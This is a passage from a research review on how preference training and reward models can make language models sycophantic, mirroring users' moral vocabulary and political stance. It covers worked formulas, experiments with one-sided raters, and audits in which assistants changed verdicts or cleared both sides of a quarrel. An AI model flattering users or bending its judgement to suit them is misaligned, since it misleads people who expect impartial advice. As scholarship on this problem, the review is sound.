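In case (a), separate raters judge the answers, 70% of them are on the care side, and nothing in the prompts reveals what the user values. The care answer wins $0.7 \times 0.65 + 0.3 \times 0.35 = 56\%$ of comparisons, so the score gap is $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24. With $\beta = 5$, the model has a global tilt: the care answer makes up 77% of its outputs, whoever is asking.

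In case (b), users rate answers to their own prompts, and the wording of each prompt shows which side the user is on. The loyalty answer wins 65% of the time after a prompt that mentions church, as does the care answer after a prompt that mentions burnout. The gap is 0.62 in each case, so the model gives users on both sides their own framing 96% of the time. It therefore mirrors users even if the pool is split evenly.

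In case (c), equal numbers of raters from both sides judge the answers to every prompt. Each answer wins half the time, so the gap is zero and training changes nothing. The prompts may still reveal the users' values, but the raters' preferences no longer depend on those values.

| Case | Framing that gains | Share of raters' choices | Share of outputs, $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
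| (a) Separate raters, 70% on the care side | Care, for everyone | 56% | 62% | 77% | 92% |
| (b) Users rate their own prompts | The user's own | 65% | 78% | 96% | 99.8% |
| (c) Both sides judge every prompt | Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If $\beta$ were 1, the model would use each framing exactly as often as raters chose it. Above 1, it would use the framing they preferred more often than they chose it. The value of 5 is only an illustration, since developers can rescale scores and adjust the penalty for moving away from the base policy.

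The 65% figure is also generous, since the ratings in *Green and Good?* suggested that people might pick a matching answer about 57% of the time. At that rate, the care answer would make up 64% of outputs in case (a), and users in case (b) would get their own framing 80% of the time. So even a weak preference could produce noticeable mirroring if training brings the model close to the theoretical optimum.

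Best-of-$N$ selection can exaggerate a preference even more, because it depends only on which answer scores highest, not by how much. If the model writes four answers and keeps the best, the favoured framing wins unless all four use the other one. In this example, it would make up 94% of outputs even if raters preferred it only 51% of the time. Real answers also differ in quality, which would weaken the effect.

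Whether the tilt in case (a) is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes between raters who stand in for the developers, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority as representatives of the public. Coyne suggests that developers may need to adjust how much weight majority and minority groups get when raters provide evidence or represent the public. But even if a 70–30 split matched the public exactly, the model would overrepresent the majority's choices, turning 56% into 77%.

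A model needs clues about the user to mirror them, but the clues don't have to be perfect. Suppose the pool in case (b) is evenly split and 80% of people who mention church are on the loyalty side. On prompts that mention church, the loyalty answer then wins 59% of comparisons and makes up 86% of the outputs. The other 20% mostly get a framing they don't share, so some users would experience mirroring as stereotyping.

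Case (c) works only because the raters' opposing preferences cancel out. If raters on both sides tried to support the user, and picked the user's framing 65% of the time whatever their own values, the model would still mirror users 96% of the time. Balancing the raters can remove the effect of self-agreement, but not a habit of siding with the user that both sides share. Developers don't strictly need raters from both sides on every prompt. If they assign raters at random from an evenly split pool, the preferences should cancel out on average, though with more noise.

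The result also depends on the base policy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) and Yao, Parihar and colleagues (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026) found signs of sycophancy before preference-based training, so a real model may already lean towards the user's framing. It may also lean heavily towards one side. If a model initially gave the loyalty answer 1% of the time, the training in case (b) would raise that to 18% for users on the loyalty side.

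Raters can teach a model to use their moral vocabulary only if the answers they compare differ in it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers tried to train models towards traditional, secular and other values, using an AI judge to pick the answer closer to each value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers to PRISM's prompts beat the originals about as often as expected by chance. Models fine-tuned on answers that one model wrote to represent diverse values won about 70% to 90% of the time. Models may therefore learn little from most existing feedback about mirroring raters' moral vocabulary, but they could learn it more easily from data that developers collect to represent more people's values.

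### When the other side has the better argument

So far the two answers have been equally good. Now suppose the loyalty answer is better reasoned because it deals properly with the objection that a career matters too. Assume also that a rater's score is the sum of quality and moral match. The loyalty answer then needs a different quality advantage in each case to make up more than half the outputs.

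In case (b), a user on the care side has a preference of 0.62 for the care answer, so the loyalty answer has to be better by more than 0.62. An answer with that advantage would win more than 65% of comparisons among raters who don't care about the moral framing. If a point on a quality scale adds 0.4 to the score, as in the earlier example of a direct test, 0.62 is about one and a half points. In case (a), an advantage of about 0.26 is enough, which corresponds to winning 56.5% of comparisons among such raters, and in case (c) any advantage is enough.

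The results below use $\beta = 5$ and a loyalty answer that would win 60% of comparisons among indifferent raters, an advantage of 0.41.

| Who rates | Who asks | How often the model gives the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters indifferent to moral framing | Anyone | 88% |
| (c) Both sides judge every prompt | Anyone | 86% |
| (a) Separate raters, 70% on the care side | Anyone | 66% |
| (b) Users rate their own prompts | Someone on the loyalty side | 99% |
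| (b) Users rate their own prompts | Someone on the care side | 26% |

In case (b), the model mostly gives the worse answer to users on the care side, though it can write the better one and almost always does for users on the loyalty side. Testing it on only one side's prompts could therefore make its moral reasoning look much better or worse than it is.

Case (a) is less harmful here, because 30% of the raters like both the framing and the reasoning of the better answer. But a loyalty answer with an advantage smaller than 0.26 would still lose to the care answer for every user.

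### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that lowers the score of answers that agree with a user's false belief. Their corrected score is

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y),$$

for prompts that contain a false belief, and the original score for all others. $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

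$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are now the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If training would make agreement more common, the penalty is just large enough to stop that. If it wouldn't, the penalty is zero.

The researchers prove that, among policies that agree no more than the base policy, this change produces the one closest to the normally trained policy. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score. The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any in the base policy remains.

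The correction works poorly for moral questions because it requires someone to know that the user's belief is false. Developers can check whether muscle turns into fat, but they can't look up whether a son who takes the promotion is failing in his duty, and people who disagree about it may both have good reasons. Even the factual benchmark contains a doubtful case, in which a user asks the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggests blue. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put religious and value-based claims in their own category instead of forcing them into true or false, but developers can't use that category to decide which answers to penalise.

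A developer could penalise answers that match the user's moral vocabulary, whether or not they are false. The same mathematics would apply. With equally good answers in case (b), a penalty of 0.62 would cancel the raters' preference and return the model to an even split. But if the penalty varies from prompt to prompt, it also cancels differences in quality. In the example where the loyalty answer is better, the model would give that answer 50% of the time to every user. Without the penalty, it gave that answer 62% of the time on average across users from both sides, so the penalty would make the model's answers worse overall.

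Shapira and colleagues also describe a version with one penalty for all prompts, which avoids this problem if good arguments are spread evenly. If the better answer matches the user's framing on half the prompts, for example, a fixed penalty of 0.62 removes the preference for matching answers but leaves the preference for better reasoning, so every user gets the better answer 88% of the time. If the better answer matched the user's framing on most prompts, the same penalty would suppress some good answers. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect matching vocabulary, and a reason to treat a match as a fault even when the user's values are relevant to the decision.

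## What happens when models are trained on one side's feedback?

A model trained mostly on one party's feedback drifts towards that party's answers, even on questions it wasn't trained on. Ali and colleagues had already found small differences between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings. Törnberg and colleagues tested this more directly with simulated raters and survey questions. Ordinary preference data seems to have a weaker effect, at least on how readily models agree with their users.

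### Two copies of the same model

Törnberg and colleagues took questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys that records how Democrats and Republicans answered each multiple-choice question. For each of 500 questions that divided the parties, an open language model wrote eight answers, each naming one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated raters each preferred the answer most popular with their own party and rejected the least popular one.

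The researchers used DPO to train two copies of the model on these choices. For one copy, 90% of the raters were Democrats, and for the other, 90% were Republicans. Both copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, without any information about who was asking.

| Model | Different answers, main experiment (average of five runs) | Different answers, lighter training |
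|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | (not tested) |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

In all five runs of each model, the copy trained on feedback from mostly Democratic raters gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats relative to Republicans. If the direction were random, a given model would show this result in all five runs about 3% of the time.

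The lighter training, which used one pass through the data instead of two and made smaller adjustments at each step, left the copies almost identical. The amount of training therefore matters a great deal, as the theory predicts, and the figures in the main experiment are not estimates of what happens in commercial products. Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90–10 split as a deliberate stress test.

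The simulated raters also made the feedback more lopsided than real people would. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A pool of real raters that is 90% Democratic would pick it 58% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.32 under the Bradley–Terry rule. The simulated raters never disagree with their party's majority, so they would pick it 90% of the time, and the gap would be 2.2.

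Every answer named a survey option, so the feedback rewarded the choice of option. Raters never had to choose between two moral arguments for the same conclusion. The experiment is therefore evidence that one-sided feedback can change a model's opinions, but only indirect evidence about its effect on the model's moral vocabulary.

### Subjects that the feedback left out

The drift also appeared on political subjects missing from the feedback. The researchers divided the questions into foreign policy, government and media, economics and welfare, and culture and identity (including immigration). They removed one subject at a time from training, then tested the copies only on that subject.

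Qwen's two copies still gave different answers to 39.8% of the questions, or 33.7% with a different prompt format. The political gap between them was at least about two thirds as large as when training covered every subject. The other models were less consistent. Mistral's copies differed in the expected direction mainly on economics and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS's differences varied with the subject and the prompt. The foreign policy result is based on only eight test questions.

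Opinions on these subjects tend to go together, so a model could learn from feedback on welfare that it should sound like a Democrat on immigration too. A harder test is whether raters' values pass to a model through feedback on subjects unrelated to politics. Two small experiments found no reliable sign that they do.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) trained one version of a language model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern version more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved far from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other, with no clear lean. Someone who compared only the Southern version with the original could easily have mistaken a general side effect of training for a shift toward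 Southern politics.

The second experiment used real ratings from PRISM. Researchers kept only everyday conversations, leaving out those about values or controversial subjects, and trained four copies of a very small Qwen model on choices by raters in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. No copy matched survey answers from its own country reliably better than those from the other three. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, such as in how often they used colons and question marks, but a classifier correctly identified which of the two had written a text only 53% of the time. With about 600 choices per country, the experiment could have missed a weak effect.

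Still, both results make it less likely that raters' moral values would spread from ratings of, say, cooking advice.

### More feedback, pooled feedback

Törnberg and colleagues used an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to test what makes the copies diverge more or less. Raising the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 50 increased the share of answers that differed between the copies from 20.6% to 32.9%. The questions and the political mix of raters stayed the same, so more feedback of the same kind was enough to widen the difference.

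Next they replaced some of each copy's raters with raters drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Different answers on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The main experiment had no pair of copies trained on the same mix of raters, so some of the different answers there could be due to chance in training. The bottom row helps estimate how many. With full pooling, the two copies' feedback differed only by chance, and they still disagreed on 3.8% of questions. If that is roughly the effect of chance, most of the 31.9% disagreement comes from the raters' politics. But each row is a single run, and chance may play a larger part in other models.

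The political gap fell too, from 0.057 to 0.009. The researchers calculated it by subtracting the share of Republicans who supported each answer from the share of Democrats who did, then comparing the two copies. A gap of 0.057 sounds small because it includes all the questions on which the copies agreed. On the questions where they disagreed, the gap was about 18 percentage points.

Pooling made the copies more alike but not necessarily neutral, because a pool that leans one way could still give both copies the same overall tilt.

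Companies that don't pool could end up in a feedback loop, in which users choose a model close to their politics, the model learns from those users, and the next users sort themselves even more sharply. Törnberg and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 users and four models, each with a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). After each round, a model's position $z$ changes according to

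$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(\bar f_t - z_t) - \lambda z_t,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average position expressed in its own users' feedback, $\eta$ is how strongly the model follows them, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the developer pulls it back to the centre. If the audience stops changing, the model settles where the two pulls cancel, at

$$z^* = \frac{\eta}{\eta+\lambda}\,\bar f.$$

In the main simulation, $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, so a model settles at 83% of its audience's average position. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.05 lowers that to 50%. When all the models learn from everyone's feedback, they stay close together.

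When models were trained on separate feedback, those that began slightly to the left or right nearly always kept their order and moved further apart. However, the main simulation assumed that users care a lot about political fit, near the top of the range that the researchers inferred from people's actual choices of chatbot. If users cared less, or the pull to the centre were stronger, the differences could shrink instead. No one has shown that people would notice the differences between the trained copies and choose between them on that basis.

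### Telling the model who is asking

A single model can also learn to answer differently depending on the user's party. In another test, Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of each model on a balanced mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with every prompt stating the user's party. On new questions, switching the stated party changed Mistral's answer 19–24% of the time, depending on the prompt format. The answers moved 5 to 8 percentage points in the expected political direction.

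Qwen changed its answer only 3–4% of the time, with almost no political shift, and GPT-OSS's results varied with the format. In the main experiment, however, Qwen had drifted most and Mistral least. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of adaptation might substitute for each other, but each model was run only once, so this could be chance.

This test resembles author-coupled labelling, because the preferred answer always suited the user's side. It supports the earlier point that a balanced pool does not by itself prevent mirroring. It also suggests that the worked example, in which users got their own framing 96% of the time, is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The simulated preferences were far more one-sided than the 65% in that example, yet even Mistral mirrored users on less than a quarter of questions.

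Real users rarely state their party, so a model would have to infer it from weaker clues. Part of Mistral's response may also predate this training, since models tend to agree with a user's stated opinions even before preference training.

### Most of the agreeableness comes earlier

Yang and colleagues traced that tendency through three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. Models like these first learn to predict text, then to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and then go through preference-based training.

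At every stage, the researchers tested whether the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, whether it sided with opinions the user had stated, and, using the ELEPHANT tests, whether it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its later value before preference training began.

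Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points.

The largest increase at this stage was on the test closest to moral vocabulary, which measures how often the model sides with the user's opinions. Users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with it about half the time.

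| Model | After text prediction | After imitating answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Tülu 3 already agreed with users most of the time, so a rise of 7.2 points after preference training cut the share of answers that went against the user by almost half, from 15.2% to 8.0%. Most of the change came from questions about philosophy, where agreement rose from 77.2% to 90.4%. On political questions, agreement rose by 3.9 points in Tülu 3 and 5.1 in OLMo 3, and fell by 1.3 in SmolLM3. SmolLM3 already agreed with users on politics 92.3% of the time, and by the covariance theorem a behaviour that common has little room to grow.

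OLMo 3's biggest jump in agreement on political questions, from 75.2% to 93.0%, came after the preference stage. Whatever its cause, the jump came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks with checkable answers.

The preference data did lean towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in each model that accompanies siding with the user. In all three models' preference data, chosen answers activated this pattern more than rejected ones. But the examples the models were trained to imitate activated it about as strongly as the preference data, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of these as preference examples.

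This measure is rougher than the behavioural tests. Two of the highest-scoring datasets consist of maths problems about characters such as "Mr. Johnson", which don't seem like flattery. The models are also small, and many of the answers they imitated came from larger models. Those larger models had already gone through preference training, so raters' tastes could have reached the small models through these answers.

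These findings are compatible with those of Törnberg and colleagues. The simulated raters saw only political questions and always sided with their party, whereas ordinary preference data covers many subjects and reflects many reasons for preferring an answer. Most pairs of answers in that data probably contain little information about a rater's politics or morals. Feedback can therefore change a model's values without being the main source of its agreeableness.

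The two studies also measured different things. A model with a Democratic tilt might agree with Democratic users more often and with Republican users less often. If the test had equal numbers of each, the model's overall agreement score could stay the same. A small change in sycophancy therefore doesn't rule out a global tilt.

### What reward models favour

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model, so it may have preferences that no rater taught it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such preferences in ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and some on Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score the possible one-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. They compared the ranks of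 2,040 words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which sorts words by the foundation they express.

When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and purity words higher. Neither combination resembles the usual profile of liberals or conservatives.

Questions about the worst thing ever provide a check, because a model that values care should rank care words low as answers. The difference between the two families reversed for care but not for authority, loyalty or purity. The results for those three may therefore reflect which words a model tends to rank highly for any question, rather than its values.

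Christian and colleagues found a related difference between reward models. Llama-based ones preferred words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones preferred words about relationships, such as "friends". The researchers traced this to the underlying language models, which differed in the same way before any preference training. The difference also appeared when the team trained its own reward models from both families on identical data, and it was hard to remove with more training.

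So reward models trained on the same raters' choices can score moral language differently. If a reward model scores the language of loyalty highly, that alone doesn't show that its raters preferred it. This evidence comes from single words, though, and the effect on full answers could be smaller.

An earlier study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), looks at whole opinions. Elle had seven open reward models score the options in 493 survey questions and converted the scores into the share of "votes" each option would get. Elle then compared these shares with real survey answers to find which of 60 demographic groups each model matched best.

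The models had similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political views were among the groups they matched worst. This pattern doesn't fit the common complaint that chatbots lean left. It may also be weak evidence about who the raters were, because a model that gives all the options similar scores spreads its votes evenly, which will fit a divided group better than one whose members nearly all agree.

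Elle also described a particular kind of person in the prompt to test whether the reward models would then favour that group's opinions. The descriptions barely had this effect, and most models matched the group better without them. Reward models like these, mostly from 2023 and 2024, would therefore do little to make a chatbot mirror its users, though training on author-coupled ratings might make a reward model more responsive.

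### When users' ratings counted for more

The best-known case of users' feedback going wrong is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, which reached all users on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

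Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This was author-coupled labelling on a very large scale, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

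A modest change in how much each signal counts can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 below a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 above it in users' ratings. The flattering answer is 0.05 behind overall if the ratings count half as much as the primary signal, and 0.2 ahead if they count equally. With $\beta = 5$ and an even split before training, that change in weight would raise the flattering answer's share of outputs from 44% to 73% without any change in people's preferences.

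Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. People in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because of the positive response. A developer that never trains on users' ratings could make the same mistake by using them to choose between finished models.

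The episode is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI said memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory would matter more for moral mirroring, because it could preserve clues to a user's values that a single prompt lacks. OpenAI described a model that became more agreeable with people in general, and did not say whether it used different moral terms with different users.

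## Do models already adapt their moral stance to the user, and when is that a fault?

Outside researchers can look for mirroring by asking a model the same question while changing the clues about who is asking. In 2026, several teams found that widely used models gave different verdicts on abortion, immigration and family quarrels depending on those clues. There is less evidence on moral vocabulary, and it is older.

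Good advice can take into account what the user values, so adapting to the user isn't always a fault. It becomes a fault when the model's judgement about what someone owes other people changes to suit the user, or when the model leaves out facts and objections the user would not welcome.

### Moral words on request

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) came closest to measuring a change in moral vocabulary alone. Simmons gave language models 3,000 short scenarios. Each prompt named a liberal or conservative identity and told the model whether to argue that the action was moral or immoral. Simmons then used three moral foundations dictionaries to measure what share of the moral words in each answer belonged to each foundation.

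Because the prompt set the verdict, the liberal and conservative answers to a scenario could differ only in their reasons and wording. Four models, five foundations and three dictionaries gave 60 comparisons. In 49 of them, the difference matched the prediction of moral foundations theory that answers written for a liberal identity would use more words about care and fairness, and answers written for a conservative one would use more about loyalty, authority and purity. In the other 11, the difference was less than one percentage point.

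One of the four models, Meta's OPT-30B, had learned only to predict text, yet its vocabulary changed too. So a model can learn which moral words go with which politics before any rater has judged its answers. Preference-based training would then only need to reward the model for using this skill. The effects were largest in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which had received further training on example answers or human preferences, but those models also differed from the others in ways unrelated to raters.

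Simmons asked the models to speak as a liberal or a conservative, rather than to talk to one, and distinguishes this ability from sycophancy. The models are several generations old, and word counts can't show whether an answer gives a good reason or only uses a phrase.

*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, a more recent paper by Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, also uses moral foundations theory. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reverses Simmons's design by setting a model's moral values and measuring its political position. However, experiments that vary the user have mainly measured political stance.

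### The user's words and the user's label

A user's choice of words can change a model's answer. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote each question twice, once in each side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

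These terms aren't perfect synonyms, so a model's answer might depend on what "illegal" implies rather than on the user's apparent politics. Either way, two people with the same question could get opposite answers because they word it differently.

The researchers also put short biographies of the user before neutral questions. When a biography said the user was liberal or conservative, the answers moved towards that side in every model with enough data. Stated politics had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education, so there is less reason to worry that models mirror users by guessing their moral views from their demographic group.

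In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models. Their main test used the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. Before some of the questions, they added a single sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Who was asking | Share of questions answered more like Democrats than Republicans, range across models |
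|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative label lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive label raised it by 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel describe the conservative shift as eight times larger, but they base that figure on a different measure, the distance between a model's answers and each party's answers along the response scale. The conservative label brought models 0.081 closer to Republicans, and the progressive label brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats.

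The size of this asymmetry depends heavily on the measure. Using the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the conservative shift is about three times as large as the liberal shift in percentage points. In log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, it is less than twice as large (1.9 against 1.1). A model that already answers most questions like a Democrat has little room to move further left (a ceiling effect).

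Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were already close to that ceiling because the models assumed a progressive asker. When the researchers asked which option the person wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time if the person had no label, 87% if labelled progressive and 19% if labelled conservative. When asked who the person was likely to be, the models nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic.

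This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A model that leans left for some other reason might also name the left-leaning option when asked what the user wants. The researchers also point out that the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). But if the conservative label brings all models to roughly the same position, those that start further left have to move further. With six models, a correlation that strong would also occur by chance about 6% of the time.

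The label is also ambiguous, because a model could interpret "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. In another version, the asker claimed to work for a conservative or a progressive think tank, which sounds less like an instruction. The same asymmetry appeared, but the shifts were smaller.

### Views revealed in conversation

People rarely start a conversation with a chatbot by stating their party. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran a preregistered experiment of 7,500 conversations with six assistants. Scripted users revealed their views over several turns of small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the assistant gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length.

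Users asked whether abortion should be legal. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| Assistant | Answers that took no position | Average score of the rest, from lowest-scoring to highest-scoring group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
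| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | (none) |

The high refusal rates suggest that multiple-choice surveys overstate how often assistants express a view in conversation. Because of these refusals, the ranges for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are based on a minority of answers.

Refusals can depend on the user too. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. An average score would hide this, because a refusal looks much like a moderate answer.

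GPT-5.5, which nearly always answered, showed little of the asymmetry in the survey experiment. Its score was 6.8 when it knew nothing about the user, about 1.6 points higher with the most favourably treated group, and 2.0 points lower with strongly conservative users. This result covers only one assistant and one topic, but it is a reason not to assume that the eightfold figure applies generally.

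Some assistants took sides on abortion before users directly asked for their position. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the assistants' replies to users' opening remarks on the topic. By the last remark, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones, while Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3. When users then asked the direct question, both assistants declined to take a position about three quarters of the time. A test that scores only the final answer could therefore miss much of the mirroring.

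How far the assistants adapted to the user depended heavily on the topic. All six moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four gave nearly identical answers to sceptics and to people who accepted the science. Grok played down the problem for strong sceptics, scoring 6.8 out of 10 with them and 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing. Timoneda concludes that an assistant's restraint on politics reflects a policy, since the pizza conversations show that it can adapt.

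These users stated opinions on the subject they then asked about, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant can infer someone's moral foundations and argue from them. It also can't show where the behaviour came from. Raters' choices could have produced it, but so could developers' written rules and instructions, and in the experiments on training stages, models already agreed with users a good deal before preference-based training began.

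### Taking both sides of a quarrel

Most people who want moral advice have a personal problem rather than a political one. The ELEPHANT tests use posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum had blamed them, though treating these as mistakes assumes that the forum was right.

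A later version of the test avoids that assumption by presenting the same quarrel from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The model may answer only that the person asking is at fault or isn't, and it fails if it tells both the teenager and the mother that they aren't.

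Klem and Peters ran 1,000 such pairs through four models, using both the developer API and the consumer app, which may add its own instructions.

| Model | Cleared both sides, developer interface | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides of wrongdoing more often in the app than through the developer interface, so tests run through that interface may understate how often most users see this behavior.

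These rates are hard to interpret on their own. Someone who flipped a coin for every post would clear both sides 25% of the time. A model that cleared 91% of people, whichever side they were on, would clear both sides about 82% of the time without favouring the asker. The test also can't record that some quarrels are nobody's fault. Researchers need to know how the model judges the same person when that person isn't the one asking.

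*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using seven models and 200 posts from the same forum. The models were first asked to comment on the narrator's actions, then sent the post as if the user had written it. Between 28% and 46% of the critical verdicts disappeared when the narrator became the user. Changes in the other direction were rare, so random variation between answers can't explain the pattern.

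The two requests also differed in that one asked for an evaluation and the other contained only the post, so a model might have left out its criticism because nobody had asked for it. Even so, most models softened their responses more when they had information about the user's feelings, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. The models often avoided giving a verdict rather than openly approving.

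### Good reasons for changing an answer

A model that never changed its answer would be a poor adviser, since users sometimes raise points it has missed. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) studied what makes models change their answers to 78 moral dilemmas, each answered on a seven-point scale.

The study found that models moved proportionally less towards positions further from their own. When an argument favoured a position one or two points away, the model typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it, compared with only 7% to 24% when the position was four or more points away. This pattern changed little after adjusting for how persuasive the arguments were.

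The supposed source of a position also affected whether models favoured it, even without an argument. When the prompt presented a position GPT-4o had not originally chosen as its own earlier answer, GPT-4o came to favour it 91% of the time. This fell to 44% when the prompt attributed the position to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. Newer models were much less likely to be swayed by a false claim about their earlier answers. In a third experiment, the more capable models mostly held their position when they had two opponents and one ally, while two weaker models increasingly gave way as opposition grew.

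A position is not more believable because it is close to the model's own or because of the name attached to it. Wang and Koch argue that models should respond to the strength of the reasons instead, but they did not score which changes were justified. A follow-up could do so by having the user object to the advice about the ageing father, either by only saying that they disagree or by mentioning that he has already arranged to live with a friend. A good adviser should change its answer much more often in the second case, whatever the user's politics.

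### When the asker should make a difference

There is a good case for adapting moral language to the user. People may not follow an argument that rests on values they don't hold, and someone who sees caring for a parent as a duty deserves an answer that takes duty seriously.

Some researchers treat this kind of adaptation as a goal. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully reflect a particular set of values when steered to. If a Catholic user asks how Catholic teaching bears on a decision, an accurate answer is not sycophancy. Simmons's models showed a rough form of this ability. But a user who asks for a Catholic answer knows which perspective they are getting. A user whose chatbot has guessed at their values may mistake the answer for impartial advice, as many people did with the agreeing chatbots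 in earlier experiments.

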